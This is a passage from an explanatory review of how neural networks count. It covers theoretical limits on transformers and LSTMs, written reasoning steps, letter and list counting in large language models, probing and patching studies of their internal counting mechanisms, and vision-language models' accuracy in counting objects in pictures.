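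The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can tell in general whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. One of these programs can check whether a string encodes a solution to such an equation. If the shortest solution is enormously long, the program outputs "no" for every string anyone could test, just like a program that always outputs "no". When the transformer's numbers have a fixed precision, there is a usable bound on string length, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

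These results mean that no general formula can guarantee that a network that succeeds on strings up to some length will succeed at every length. To get that guarantee for a particular network, researchers have to examine how it works. The results concern the hardest cases, so they don't imply that strings like aaabbb are difficult.

### Written steps as a loop

A chain of thought can give a transformer the loop it lacks, because the transformer runs through all its layers again for each symbol it writes. To count a row, it could write 1 for the first item, 2 for the second and so on. On each pass it only has to find the next item and the last number it wrote. A longer row takes more passes but not a larger network. Writing the count also prevents the kind of drift seen in the LSTM, since a written 7 can't slip to 6.98.

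This works only if the model keeps attending to the right place. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, studied how this depends on the type of problem. They trained a one-layer transformer to track something through a series of changes and write down its state after each one. Some problems were like moving the hand of a six-hour clock, where only one move leads from any given hour to any other. Counting that starts again after six is a problem of this kind. Others were like following a ball hidden under one of five cups as someone shuffles them, where many shuffles take the ball from the second position to the fourth.

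Huang and colleagues proved that ordinary training teaches the network to solve short clock and cup problems by writing out steps. The trained network can also solve much longer clock problems, but it can solve cup problems only up to some fixed multiple of the training length, because its attention drifts towards irrelevant steps. Their experiments showed the same difference. Unlike Sälzer's theorem, which covers only what a network could do with the right weights, this one also covers what training finds, but only for one small network and an artificial task.

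Huang and colleagues also found a way for the network to solve longer cup problems. The network solves problems twice as long as those it has trained on, then trains on its own written solutions. They proved that each round doubles the length it can handle, up to the longest problem their setup allows. Nobody supplies new answers, so by the test we applied to the odometer, the network had the means to solve longer problems than its first results suggested.

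Transformers can solve some problems only by writing out steps. Computer scientists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. They believe, but haven't proved, that following the cups through any number of shuffles requires deeper circuits. If they are right, making each layer wider won't help. Shallow circuits can count and compute parity, so for these tasks written steps mainly make a general method easier to learn.

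Training on written steps doesn't always produce a method that works at any length. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sets of linked sums with up to 32 values to work out, then tested them on sets with up to 128. Networks trained to write out their steps got rapidly worse beyond 32. A redesigned transformer solved problems several times larger than those in training. It applied the same layers repeatedly, with more rounds for larger problems, and the researchers trained it on what each round should compute. Between rounds it also converted its internal values to a fixed set of symbols, which stops small errors from building up as they did in the LSTM.

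In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) got much further by giving a small recurrent network an unlimited grid to write on. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. It learned from records of a program doing sums by the school method. The records included what the program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state, such as whether it was carrying a one. After training on 250 worked additions with numbers of at most three digits, the network added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest the researchers tested.

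The tests included numbers made of a single repeated digit because an earlier network had done well on random sums but failed on long chains of carrying. Papazov and colleagues also extracted a simple set of rules from the trained network and proved that these rules match the school method, so they are correct for numbers of any length. Applying the proof to the network itself requires assumptions that the researchers could check only by experiment.

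GRUs trained this way also did binary arithmetic on numbers far longer than those in training. A GRU's own state can't hold an unlimited count, but it doesn't need to when the digits are on the grid. However, the researchers gave the network the grid and showed it every step, so it didn't have to invent the method.

### Which limits yield to size

More resources remove some of these limits. Extra precision lets a network distinguish larger counts, and adding numbers at each position raises the ceiling in the design that has one. A network with a separate output for each number can count further with more outputs, but each new output needs training.

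Larger weights are a less clear case. In Shaffy's setting, the same formula works at every length with a larger *g*, so going from 100 to 1,000 needs no new mechanism. But the network doesn't itself apply the formula for *g*, and adding parameters doesn't adjust the weights. Extending the count therefore requires either more training or a person who applies the formula.

Yang and colleagues cite an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of size. Networks with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers, but none could add 20-digit numbers. The sixtyfold increase in size didn't help, but training on 30-digit numbers made it possible to add 60-digit numbers. One of Papazov's networks had only 4,335 parameters and learned to carry out programs written on its grid, including five that weren't used in training. Its training was too different for a fair comparison,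 but the result shows that a very small network can implement a general procedure.

Adding more units would not remove the GRU's bounded state or the transformer's averaging, because both come from how these networks update and combine their numbers. An LSTM can keep a running count, and so can a network whose attention adds instead of averaging. A larger transformer often has more layers, so it can carry out more steps before it answers, but a long enough string can still need more steps than the transformer has layers. Even a small network can take as many steps as the string requires if it has a loop.

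## How large language models count in text

For a while, the best-known failure of language models was miscounting the r's in "strawberry". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives the word as three tokens, the last of which is "berry". To answer correctly, it must have learned that "berry" contains two r's and then add the r that comes before it. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave the wrong number of r's for about 15% of 7,790 words.

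Tokens may not fully explain why models miscount letters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word, and concluded that counting was the main problem. It also acknowledged that a model might not know that "berry" has two r's, which would produce the same errors. To separate the two causes, researchers need to have models count things that tokens don't hide.

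Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven openly available models to count lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists contained common words and others random strings of characters, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Random strings may be easier to tell apart, but the extra tokens did not make these lists harder to count.

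In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) sent models 20 to 60 letters, one per message, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Seven models that answered directly did little or no better than guessing, even though no letter was hidden inside a longer token. So hidden letters make it harder to count the r's in "strawberry", but models also have trouble counting letters sent separately.

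Newer models usually get "strawberry" right. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows examples from November 2025 in which leading models answered the "strawberry" question correctly but failed on misspelled and invented words. It also presents evidence that developers had trained models on that question, which would be like adding one line to the table of strokes. The examples come from a few attempts to trip up models that developers have since replaced, so they don't show how well current models count letters.

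### How far models can count in one pass

A model that answers directly has to find the total in a single pass through its layers. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models from several developers to count the records of a certain kind scattered through a passage of about 1,000 tokens. The median accuracy of direct answers was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

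Larger models often count more accurately. In the experiment by Ait Hou and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters correctly counted 58%, 70% and 86% of the lists of common words. But a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly counted only 43%, and an OLMo model with 32 billion only 30%. Size seems to help within the Qwen family, but a model's training and design can matter just as much.

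Dai and Fan made the most extensive measurements of recent frontier models, testing 205 models on rows of identical items. They found the length up to which each model gave the exact number more often than not. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. The median rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text models could take in grew about 80-fold.

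These limits also depend on what the model counts. One frontier model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) separated them. A person who counts by pointing at each letter wouldn't have this problem. Even so, models that counted further with one symbol generally counted further with the others.

### Finding the count inside a model

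A model that gives a wrong count may still contain information about the right one. Researchers can look for it with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. When the models tested by Ait Hou and colleagues gave a wrong total, a probe could still recover the true count 85% to 96% of the time. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and calls the problem a "routing failure", meaning that the count is present but doesn't reach the output.

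However, the probe used by Ait Hou and colleagues didn't work for counts outside the range it was trained on. This suggests that the model encodes a limited range of numbers, and doesn't show that the model could keep adding one indefinitely.

A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information. To test this, researchers change the model's activity and see whether the answer changes. In one common method, called patching, they copy activity from a run with one input into a run with another. If a model given five items answers "eight" after researchers copy in part of the activity from a run with eight items, that part helps determine the answer.

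In six models, Dai and Fan tried changing the count that their probe could read at the end of the input, but the models' answers rarely changed. Changing the count across the positions of the items altered the answers in three of the models. So a probe can find a count in one place while the model relies on activity elsewhere.

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, used patching and other methods to study how models count repeated items. They report an internal counter that updates with each item and is stored mainly at the last item. They could also extract a count and transfer it to another context. Lower layers encoded small counts and higher layers larger ones. If this pattern is general, adding layers might let a model count further in one pass, which would be a difference of scale.

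Hasani and colleagues also found that models use separators, such as commas, as a shortcut for keeping track of items, which could help explain why section signs caused so much trouble. *Counting Circuits* (2026) objects that they rely too heavily on probes and very simple artificial data. The transfers between contexts are stronger evidence than the probes, but Shan and colleagues tried a similar intervention on two other models and couldn't reliably raise or lower the answer.

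### When to start a new line

Models may have better mechanisms for the kinds of counting that ordinary text requires. When every line in a document has about the same maximum length, a model has to know whether another word will fit in order to predict the next token. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines could have up to 50 characters and the current line had 42. A space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model had to start a new line before "aluminum".

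The model seems to estimate the length of a line rather than add one for each character. Parts of its first layer start from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The next layer makes the estimate more precise. Other parts of the model compare it with the length of earlier lines and respond when little room is left on the current one.

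The model represents counts internally as points along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinct. Along a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or require very large values at one end. A separate direction for every count would use too much of the model's capacity.

To test whether the model uses this curve, the researchers erased those six dimensions, which damaged its predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other predictions. They also replaced the activity for a count of 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, and this changed whether the model started a new line.

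The researchers could even produce something like an optical illusion. The characters "@@" appear in records of changes to computer code, where they can mark a new place to start counting. Inserting them into ordinary text without changing the length of the line made the model worse at predicting the line break. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect. The mechanism works for many line lengths, but it depends on cues the model learned from familiar kinds of text.

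*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the study on openly available models and found that size alone didn't determine how well a model predicted line breaks.

### One countdown for many tasks

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences of a given length that ended in a particular word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope", so it had to keep track of how many words were left.

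To find where the model stored the requested sentence length, researchers ran it on two requests that differed only in the number of words they asked for. Copying the activity at the token "-word" from the run for the shorter sentence into the run for the longer one made the model much more likely to write the final word early. This worked from about the fourth layer to the eighteenth and then suddenly stopped working, so the model must have read the length by then. Three components in the eighteenth layer read it, and their combined response grew as the end of the sentence approached.

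The same components also work with unstated lengths. The researchers showed the model two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and had it predict where a third would end. When they replaced the activity at the closing marks with activity from shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

They then searched a large collection of text for other places where these components were active, and found examples including the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, haiku and table cells. The mechanism therefore responds in many tasks, although the researchers chose the examples by hand and tested its effect on the output in only a few settings. It compares a current position with a target whether the units are words or characters, so it is more general than a separate table for each task.

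The model nearly always wrote the right number of words when the target was ten or fewer. For longer targets, its errors grew slowly, and the median error was just under four words at a target of 24.

### How similar this is to human estimation

Like language models, people are exact with small numbers and approximate with larger ones, although people's exact range for dots ends at about four. Each unit that Gurnee and colleagues studied responds to a range of character counts, and the ranges get wider as the counts increase. The same is true of neurons that respond to four or more dots.

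The model's codes can be more precise, however. An early estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku was typically off by about five characters on lines of up to 150, whereas a person with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would typically be off by 15 when estimating a hundred dots. Gurnee and colleagues call the parallels with biology suggestive but not perfect.

When models give a total, their mistakes often look nothing like the errors in human estimates. In the study by Ait Hou and colleagues, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave the right total for every list of ten common words but for only 5% of lists of eleven. It often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. A person whose estimates became gradually less precise wouldn't be perfect at ten and nearly always wrong at eleven.

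The same mistake can also have different causes in different models. When Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of part of a late layer, they corrected about 20% of this Qwen model's errors on odd-length lists but only about 5% of such errors in a Gemma model.

### Writing the steps out

Shan and colleagues also tested models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. This raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over different numbers of records and lengths of text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with five records.

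| Model | Direct, 1,000 tokens | Steps, 1,000 tokens | Direct, 20,000 tokens | Steps, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37 | 100 | 33 | 43 |
| Nemotron v2, 9 billion parameters | 40 | 100 | 3 | 33 |
| Nemotron 3, 4 billion parameters | 47 | 97 | 13 | 73 |

On the short passage, the largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, scored 100% even without written steps, so size and steps could each solve the problem. On the long passage, written steps raised the score of a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters from 43% to 93%, a far larger gain than the small model's. The smaller, newer Nemotron model did better than the larger, older one, which also suggests that size isn't the only factor.

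A model that answers directly spreads its attention over many records at once, whereas a model that writes a list first attends mainly to the next record at each step. Shan and colleagues tested which text the final answer depended on by erasing the internal activity for either the original records or the completed list. In Qwen3-8B, erasing the records left accuracy at 97%, while erasing the list reduced it to 1%.

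The models tested by Xue and colleagues also changed their method when they reasoned in writing. Their direct answers depended too much on the last few letters, but with written reasoning every letter had roughly equal influence. The reasoning got longer as the number of letters increased, as one would expect if the models were going through the letters again. In a separate test, ten rounds of feedback on whether their direct answers were right made the models more confident and less accurate. They needed to write out the steps each time, somewhat as adults need to say numbers in their heads to count exactly.

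Shan and colleagues think that Qwen3-8B keeps an internal count as it writes a list, even when it doesn't number the items. To test this, they copied the model's internal activity from the end of one item to the end of the item before it. In 24 of 30 trials, the model skipped an item and continued from the later place in the list, which it never did without the later item's activity. But that activity also contained information about which city the record named. The model may have located the record after that city, which requires keeping its place but not tracking a number.

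Details that differ between records let models keep their place, but rows of identical items have no such details. Dai and Fan turned reasoning on and off in 77 models. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero.

### Letting the model run code

A short program can count a row of any length that fits in the computer's memory. But if the model has to type the row into the program, it may make a mistake before the counting begins. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy rows of identical items into a tool, and neither copied exactly beyond a few hundred items. They could still copy longer rows than they could count, so code could extend their range, but only as far as they could copy accurately. A program that reads the original text from a file avoids these copying errors. Two models are too few to show whether larger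 ones copy better.

An older dispute shows why it matters whether a model can run code. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve a wide range of analogy problems. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and separately Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, replied that models did much worse when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order. Both pairs took this as evidence that GPT-3's success depended on similarity to the training data.

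One problem used an alphabet that began x y l k w and contained the sequence j r q a h. The task was to change j r q a in the same way that x y l k changes to x y l w. The last letter moves one place forward in the new alphabet, so the answer is j r q h. In harder problems, letters moved two places.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that GPT-4 understood the analogies but had trouble finding the letters' positions, which required counting. When they tested a version that could write and run code, it used code to find the positions without being told to, and solved the problems about as well as people did. GPT-4 without code did much worse.

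This is good evidence that failing these problems doesn't always mean failing to see the analogy. But counting may not have been the only obstacle, because the two versions differed in more than access to code. The researchers told the version without code to give only an answer, while the other could also write out its reasoning, and that may explain part of the improvement. GPT-4 could also solve the example above without counting, by finding "a" in the new alphabet and reading the next letter. A fairer comparison would have let both versions write out their reasoning and only one run code.

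The GPT-4 result is now dated, but the same confusion could affect newer tests. If a problem combines counting with another kind of reasoning, a wrong answer doesn't show which part the model got wrong.

### A general procedure or a longer range of examples

Written steps might help for either of two reasons. The model may have learned a general procedure, such as finding the next item and adding it to the list, which it can repeat as long as it has room to write. Or it may have learned to imitate worked examples, so that it succeeds on longer lists than it can count directly but fails on lists too different from those in its training.

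An experiment on small networks shows that the improvement doesn't require a large network. Shan and colleagues trained two transformers of the same size to count certain letters in scrambled passages of Shakespeare. The one that listed each letter before answering got 95% right, and the one that answered directly got 21%. But the passages contained only one to ten of those letters, so the network could have learned either a general procedure or one that works only for short lists.

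How accuracy falls as lists get longer could help to distinguish between the explanations. If the model is equally likely to make a mistake on each item, its accuracy should fall as in the arithmetic for pictures with many details. The newer Nemotron model in the table got five records right 73% of the time in a long passage, which would mean an error rate of about 6% per record. In passages of the same length, it should get ten records right about 54% of the time and twenty about 29%. If accuracy is close to this for short lists but falls much faster beyond a certain number of records, the model's method probably doesn't extend to longer lists.

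Dai and Fan's measurements don't fit the idea that models have the same independent chance of a mistake on each item. If models made mistakes that way, a row would have to become about seven times as long for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. Accuracy typically fell that far over a range only about a tenth as long as the model's counting limit, including when models used reasoning. This sudden drop doesn't prove that the models relied on stored answers, because the LSTM that kept a slightly inaccurate running count also failed abruptly once its small errors had added up.

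Some mistakes look more like faults in a counter than like guesses. Past its counting limit, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low, as if an odometer's hundreds wheel had failed to turn. The last digit was correct throughout the test. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the mistake could have happened in those steps.

A better test would use items that are easy to tell apart, so the model is less likely to lose its place. Researchers could invent a set of number words, explain the rule for making more, and show the model a few short examples of counting. They could then ask it to count much longer lists by writing out each step, while keeping the model unchanged and the items equally easy to find. If it kept producing the right new words with about the same error rate per item at 20, 200 and 2,000 items, it would be hard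 to explain its success as imitation of familiar lists. If its error rate rose sharply at some length, and training on longer examples only increased that length, writing out the steps would have helped it count longer lists without giving it a general way to count.

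## How vision models count objects in pictures

In 2019 Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder studied a network that had been trained to recognise objects in photographs but had been taught nothing about number. When they showed it patterns of dots, some of its units each responded most to a particular number of dots and less to numbers further from it, as some neurons in monkeys and people do.

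In the same year, Xiaolin Wu and colleagues reported that deep learning had a "cognitive deficit" in numerosity. They found that networks trained on examples didn't learn to recognise small numbers of items independently of the items' appearance. They could build a network by hand that did the task, so the problem was that training didn't produce one, much as with transformers and parity.

The two findings are compatible, because a network can contain a unit tuned to number without having learned to name numbers. A simple circuit can produce such a unit. Suppose the activity of one unit equals the number of dots, while a second unit stays at zero up to five dots and then rises by one for each further dot. A third unit that subtracts twice the second from the first gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 for one to nine dots, so it responds most strongly to five. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues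 found number-tuned units even in untrained networks with random weights.

These units show that a network can easily get a rough quantity from a picture, but not that it uses the quantity to answer questions. Having one unit tuned to five and another tuned to six also doesn't give the network the rule that six comes after five.

### Up to ten apples

A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text. Its vision encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model processes these lists along with the question. In *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024) tested whether such models could name the number of objects in a picture, a task from research with children. The pictures showed one to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art objects. The researchers also asked image generators to draw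 a given number of things.

The systems had to meet the standards psychologists use to classify children as two-knowers or three-knowers. To pass at six, for instance, a model had to answer "six" at least 67% of the time when there were six objects, and less than half the time when there weren't.

| System | Task | Correct | Highest number passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | naming | 28% | 1 at most |
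| BLIP-2 | naming | 30% | 1 at most |
| Gemini | naming | 71% | 6 |
| GPT-4V | naming | 74% | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | drawing | 33% | 2 |
| DALL-E 2 | drawing | 39% | 3 |
| DALL-E 3 | drawing | 48% | 4 |

Children don't pass through a stage of knowing exactly six numbers, because after three or four they can count out a set of any size within their list of number words. But a six-knower, which passes at six and fails at seven, may not have learned six separate answers. Estimating alone, with a Weber fraction of 0.08, would give the right answer about 70% of the time at six and 63% at seven, and would produce the same pattern of passing and failing.

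The models' errors are more informative than their overall accuracy. DALL-E 3's errors were consistent with Weber's law for every kind of object, and GPT-4V's for most kinds, but Gemini's mostly followed no steady trend. Each test used at most ten numbers, so this is weak evidence that any of the models estimates as people do. ViLT and BLIP-2 favoured certain answers, such as four and six, and made different mistakes with different kinds of object. DALL-E 2 sometimes drew the wrong number of dots but arranged them in the shape of the requested digit.

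In *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025) tested newer systems and compared models of different sizes. Larger models generally did better, but even the most advanced were unreliable, especially with more than four objects, and the researchers doubt that size alone will lead to systematic counting. They partly blame the training data, in which large numbers of objects are rare and captions often contain numbers unrelated to how many things are in the picture. Developers could correct both faults, but a model might then name larger numbers correctly only because it had seen more examples of them, without having learned to count.

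*Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?*, a study of the image generator Parti, also found that performance jumped between the versions with 350 million and 3 billion parameters. But an unusual adjective in the request was enough to disrupt the counting.

### Birds with three legs

A model can give the right number for a familiar object without counting. If it recognises a chicken, it can answer "two legs" from what it has learned about chickens. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things so that answering from prior knowledge would give the wrong number. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed a piece from the starting position in chess.

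Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones. They counted the legs correctly for 1% of the altered birds and 2.5% of the altered mammals. About 76% of all answers about the altered pictures gave the number for the ordinary object, and these answers made up roughly nine in ten of the mistakes.

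Three is a small number, and the researchers kept only pictures in which the extra leg was clear, so neither high counts nor unclear pictures explain the failure. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, while writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by two to six. Both results suggest that the model recognises the object and then gives a stored answer. Patterns within a picture also influence the answer. When Vo and colleagues made grids of circles or tally marks, each with its own pattern, and changed one cell, the models often gave the number that the pattern would predict for that cell.

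On some of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models wrote longer reasoning, then fell as the reasoning grew longer still. Models may write more about questions that are hard for them, so the fall may not mean that longer reasoning does harm.

These models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them. ChatGPT and Gemini couldn't draw the spider correctly in 2026, which suggests that image generators still have a similar problem. Even so, a model that answers "two" for a three-legged bird may be able to count legs but not do it. The altered pictures show that a perfect score on ordinary pictures is poor evidence of counting.

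### Stones on a Go board

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model from scratch so that it could not rely on stored knowledge. Its task was to count the black stones on a 19-by-19 Go board and ignore the white ones. The model first learned to count characters in text up to 99. It then learned to count stones, but only up to 49, while its training on text continued. It had therefore used the numbers from 50 to 99 for text but had not been trained on any board with that many black stones.

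The model counted perfectly up to 99 characters and up to 49 stones, but it got every board with 50 or more stones wrong. Its wrong answers clustered at 49 and at small numbers such as 5 and 6, and sometimes it gave no answer. The answers of 49 resemble the output of the table of strokes that returns its closest entry.

Counting in text also failed at 100. Pang and colleagues say in one place that the network had learned the successor function up to 99, and in another that it had not learned a rule that works at any length. The second description seems right, and it makes the failure with stones less surprising, because the network had no unlimited rule to apply to them. Some transfer might still have been possible, since some of Chang and Bisk's transformers could count one symbol to higher numbers after practice with larger numbers of another.

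To find where counting fails, Pang and colleagues divided it into seeing the stones, representing how many there are, and naming the number. For the first step, they trained a linear probe on boards with up to 49 stones to predict from the vision encoder's activity whether a given point held a black stone. Summing the probe's outputs over all 361 points gave the right total on boards with as many as 120 stones. On boards within the trained range, erasing the activity for one to five stones lowered the network's answer by exactly the number erased, so the network was using this information.

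For the second step, the network had to determine whether a board and a line of text contained the same number of items. It was trained on this task only with boards of up to 49 stones. With 50 to 99 stones it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but its accuracy began to fall partway through that range and was at chance from 100. The result is stronger evidence of counting if the mismatched numbers were close together, because telling 75 from 76 takes something close to a count, whereas a rough estimate is enough to tell 75 from 30.

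That left naming, and Pang and colleagues propose that the network has separate representations of number for pictures and for text, connected only by the pairs it was trained on. As evidence, they looked for the smallest set of attention components that each task needs, and in 74% of cases the sets for pictures and text shared no components. But small sets often fail to overlap by chance. If a network had 24 components and each task needed three, two random sets would share none 66% of the time. The comparison task also counts against a complete separation, because a network with no link between the two representations couldn't match a board of 75 stones to a line of 75 characters.

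Pang and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a full-sized model, on six-by-six boards with up to 20 black stones. Although the model reasoned in writing before it answered, its accuracy fell sharply after five stones and was close to zero by 15. The probe still gave nearly the right total. The model's wrong answers for boards were widely scattered, as estimates would be, while those for text were often off by exactly one.

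They conclude that more data alone won't solve the problem. The small network does show that practice with large numbers in text doesn't necessarily help with pictures. But they tested only one size of each model and didn't vary the amount of data, so their study can't show how much larger models or more data would help.

### What a probe can prove

Pang's probe gives a yes-or-no result for one point of the board, and the researchers add up the results. This is good evidence that the vision encoder picks out each stone, even on boards much fuller than those it was trained on. But it doesn't show that the network represents the number 75 anywhere. A simple program could get the same number from the picture file by finding the black stones and counting them. The network may be unable to do that addition itself.

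*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found signs of number in the early layers of vision encoders. Both weak and strong models had them, but they differed mainly in the language model, so Fu and colleagues think most of the difference in accuracy arises there. One of their probes read the average activity over all the patches of the picture. If the activity for each patch shows whether that patch contains part of an object, the average gives the share of patches that do, so the averaging does much of the adding.

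A second problem is that the dots were all the same size in the pictures Fu and colleagues used to train their probes. Twice as many dots covered twice as much of the picture, so a probe could score well by measuring the coloured area. They also made pictures in which the total area stayed nearly the same as the number changed. A probe that worked on those would be better evidence that the model represents number. They acknowledge that their probe results are only correlations.

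El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on pictures of one to nine objects. Their main probes read the activity at a single position, the end of the question, so the model, not the probe, must have worked out any total found there. Most kinds of probe scored above 80% at finding the true number, while the models' own answers were right between 24% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the pictures. Probes could also read the true number in earlier layers than they could read the model's eventual answer. This supports the idea that a model can work out a count, or something close to it, and then give a different answer.

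The objects in the artificial pictures had a fixed size, so the results could again reflect area rather than number. A probe that placed all the numbers on one straight scale did poorly, especially in later layers, but one that chose among separate labels did well. The model's activity therefore contains patterns that distinguish one to nine objects, but these results give no reason to expect the right pattern for ten.

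To test whether the patterns affect the answer, El-Shangiti and colleagues shifted the activity in one model, InternVL2-1B, away from the pattern for the number the model had given and towards the pattern for the true number. On one set of pictures, accuracy rose from 27% to 46%, while random changes of the same kind didn't help. So the patterns do influence the answer. But the researchers used the true number to choose the direction, so the shift itself could have supplied the right count, and the result doesn't show that the model already had it.

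The researchers also trained a probe to predict when a model's answer was wrong. When it predicted an error, they told the model its answer was wrong and asked again. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points. Guessing could produce part of that gain even without a hidden count, because a model told its answer is wrong has only eight numbers left, so a blind guess would be right one time in eight. InternVL2-1B got about three quarters of the artificial pictures wrong, so guessing could add about nine points. Its gain was smaller than that on three of the four sets. Qwen3-VL-8B gained more than guessing could explain on all four, which is better evidence that it could find the right number on a second attempt.

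### Size and range

El-Shangiti and Fu both tested models of different sizes from the same family. The first two rows of the table show results averaged across El-Shangiti's four sets of artificial pictures, and the last two show results from Fu.

| Family | Objects | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 1 to 9 | 26% (1 billion parameters) | 39% (4 billion) |
| Qwen3-VL | 1 to 9 | 69% (2 billion) | 82% (8 billion) |
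| InternVL3 | 1 to 100 | 16% (1 billion) | 77% (8 billion) |
| Qwen3-VL | 1 to 100 | 78% (4 billion) | 84% (8 billion) |

The larger model was more accurate every time, and in one family it clearly handled larger numbers too. Fu's pictures showed 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 objects, each equally often. A model that was always right up to 11 and always wrong above it would score 58%, so InternVL3-8B must have counted many of the larger sets correctly. The small version scored 16%, about what a model would score if it got only two of the twelve numbers right.

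Factors other than size also matter. Qwen3-VL-4B did as well as InternVL3-8B. A LLaVA model from 2023 scored 27% and one from 2024 scored 71%, though both have language models of about 7 billion parameters.

Fu's test was also multiple choice, with the twelve numbers as the options, so a model could do well by estimating. Suppose a person estimates with a Weber fraction of 0.15 and picks the nearest option. By the arithmetic used earlier for dots, they would be right about 80% of the time for the four numbers from 5 to 18, and about 83% for the four from 29 to 100. These figures are similar because the options get further apart as the numbers grow. The four best models got 86% in the lower range but only 52% in the upper one, and above 50 they tended to answer too low. People also tend to underestimate large sets, but Weber's law alone wouldn't produce this drop in accuracy.

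The kind of picture can matter more than the size of the model. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right number for 84% of Fu's pictures, but the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family failed at 15 stones on Pang's boards, where it had to ignore white stones and had no list of answers to choose from. Researchers would have to test every size of model in a family on the same pictures, without answer options, to find how much further each one can count.

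### Pointing at each object

Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, tested leading models of late 2025 on computer-generated scenes of 8 to 40 solid shapes. They asked the models to give the number directly, to label each object first, or to mark each object's position with a box and label it first. With the best method for each model, Gemini 2.5 Pro was exactly right 80% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 61%, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL 30%, and GPT-5 21%.

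Marking and labelling each object made a large difference for Claude and a moderate one for Gemini, but no reliable difference for GPT-5. In photographs it helped only Gemini, which gave the exact count for about half the photographs in one of two collections. All the models scored 4% or less on the other collection, but many of its official counts are doubtful. Developers have since replaced these models, so current ones may score higher than these 2025 results.

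Most of the models did better when the objects differed in shape or colour. Averaged over the three methods, Gemini was right 70% of the time when shapes varied and 53% when they were all the same. Hou and colleagues suspect that models count some identical objects twice and miss others. The language models that lost track of their position in rows of identical items seem to have had the same problem.

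The instructions for marking objects were to list positions and labels, not to give a total. A program can then count the items in the list without error. So this method may test whether a model can find every object once, but not whether it can count them.

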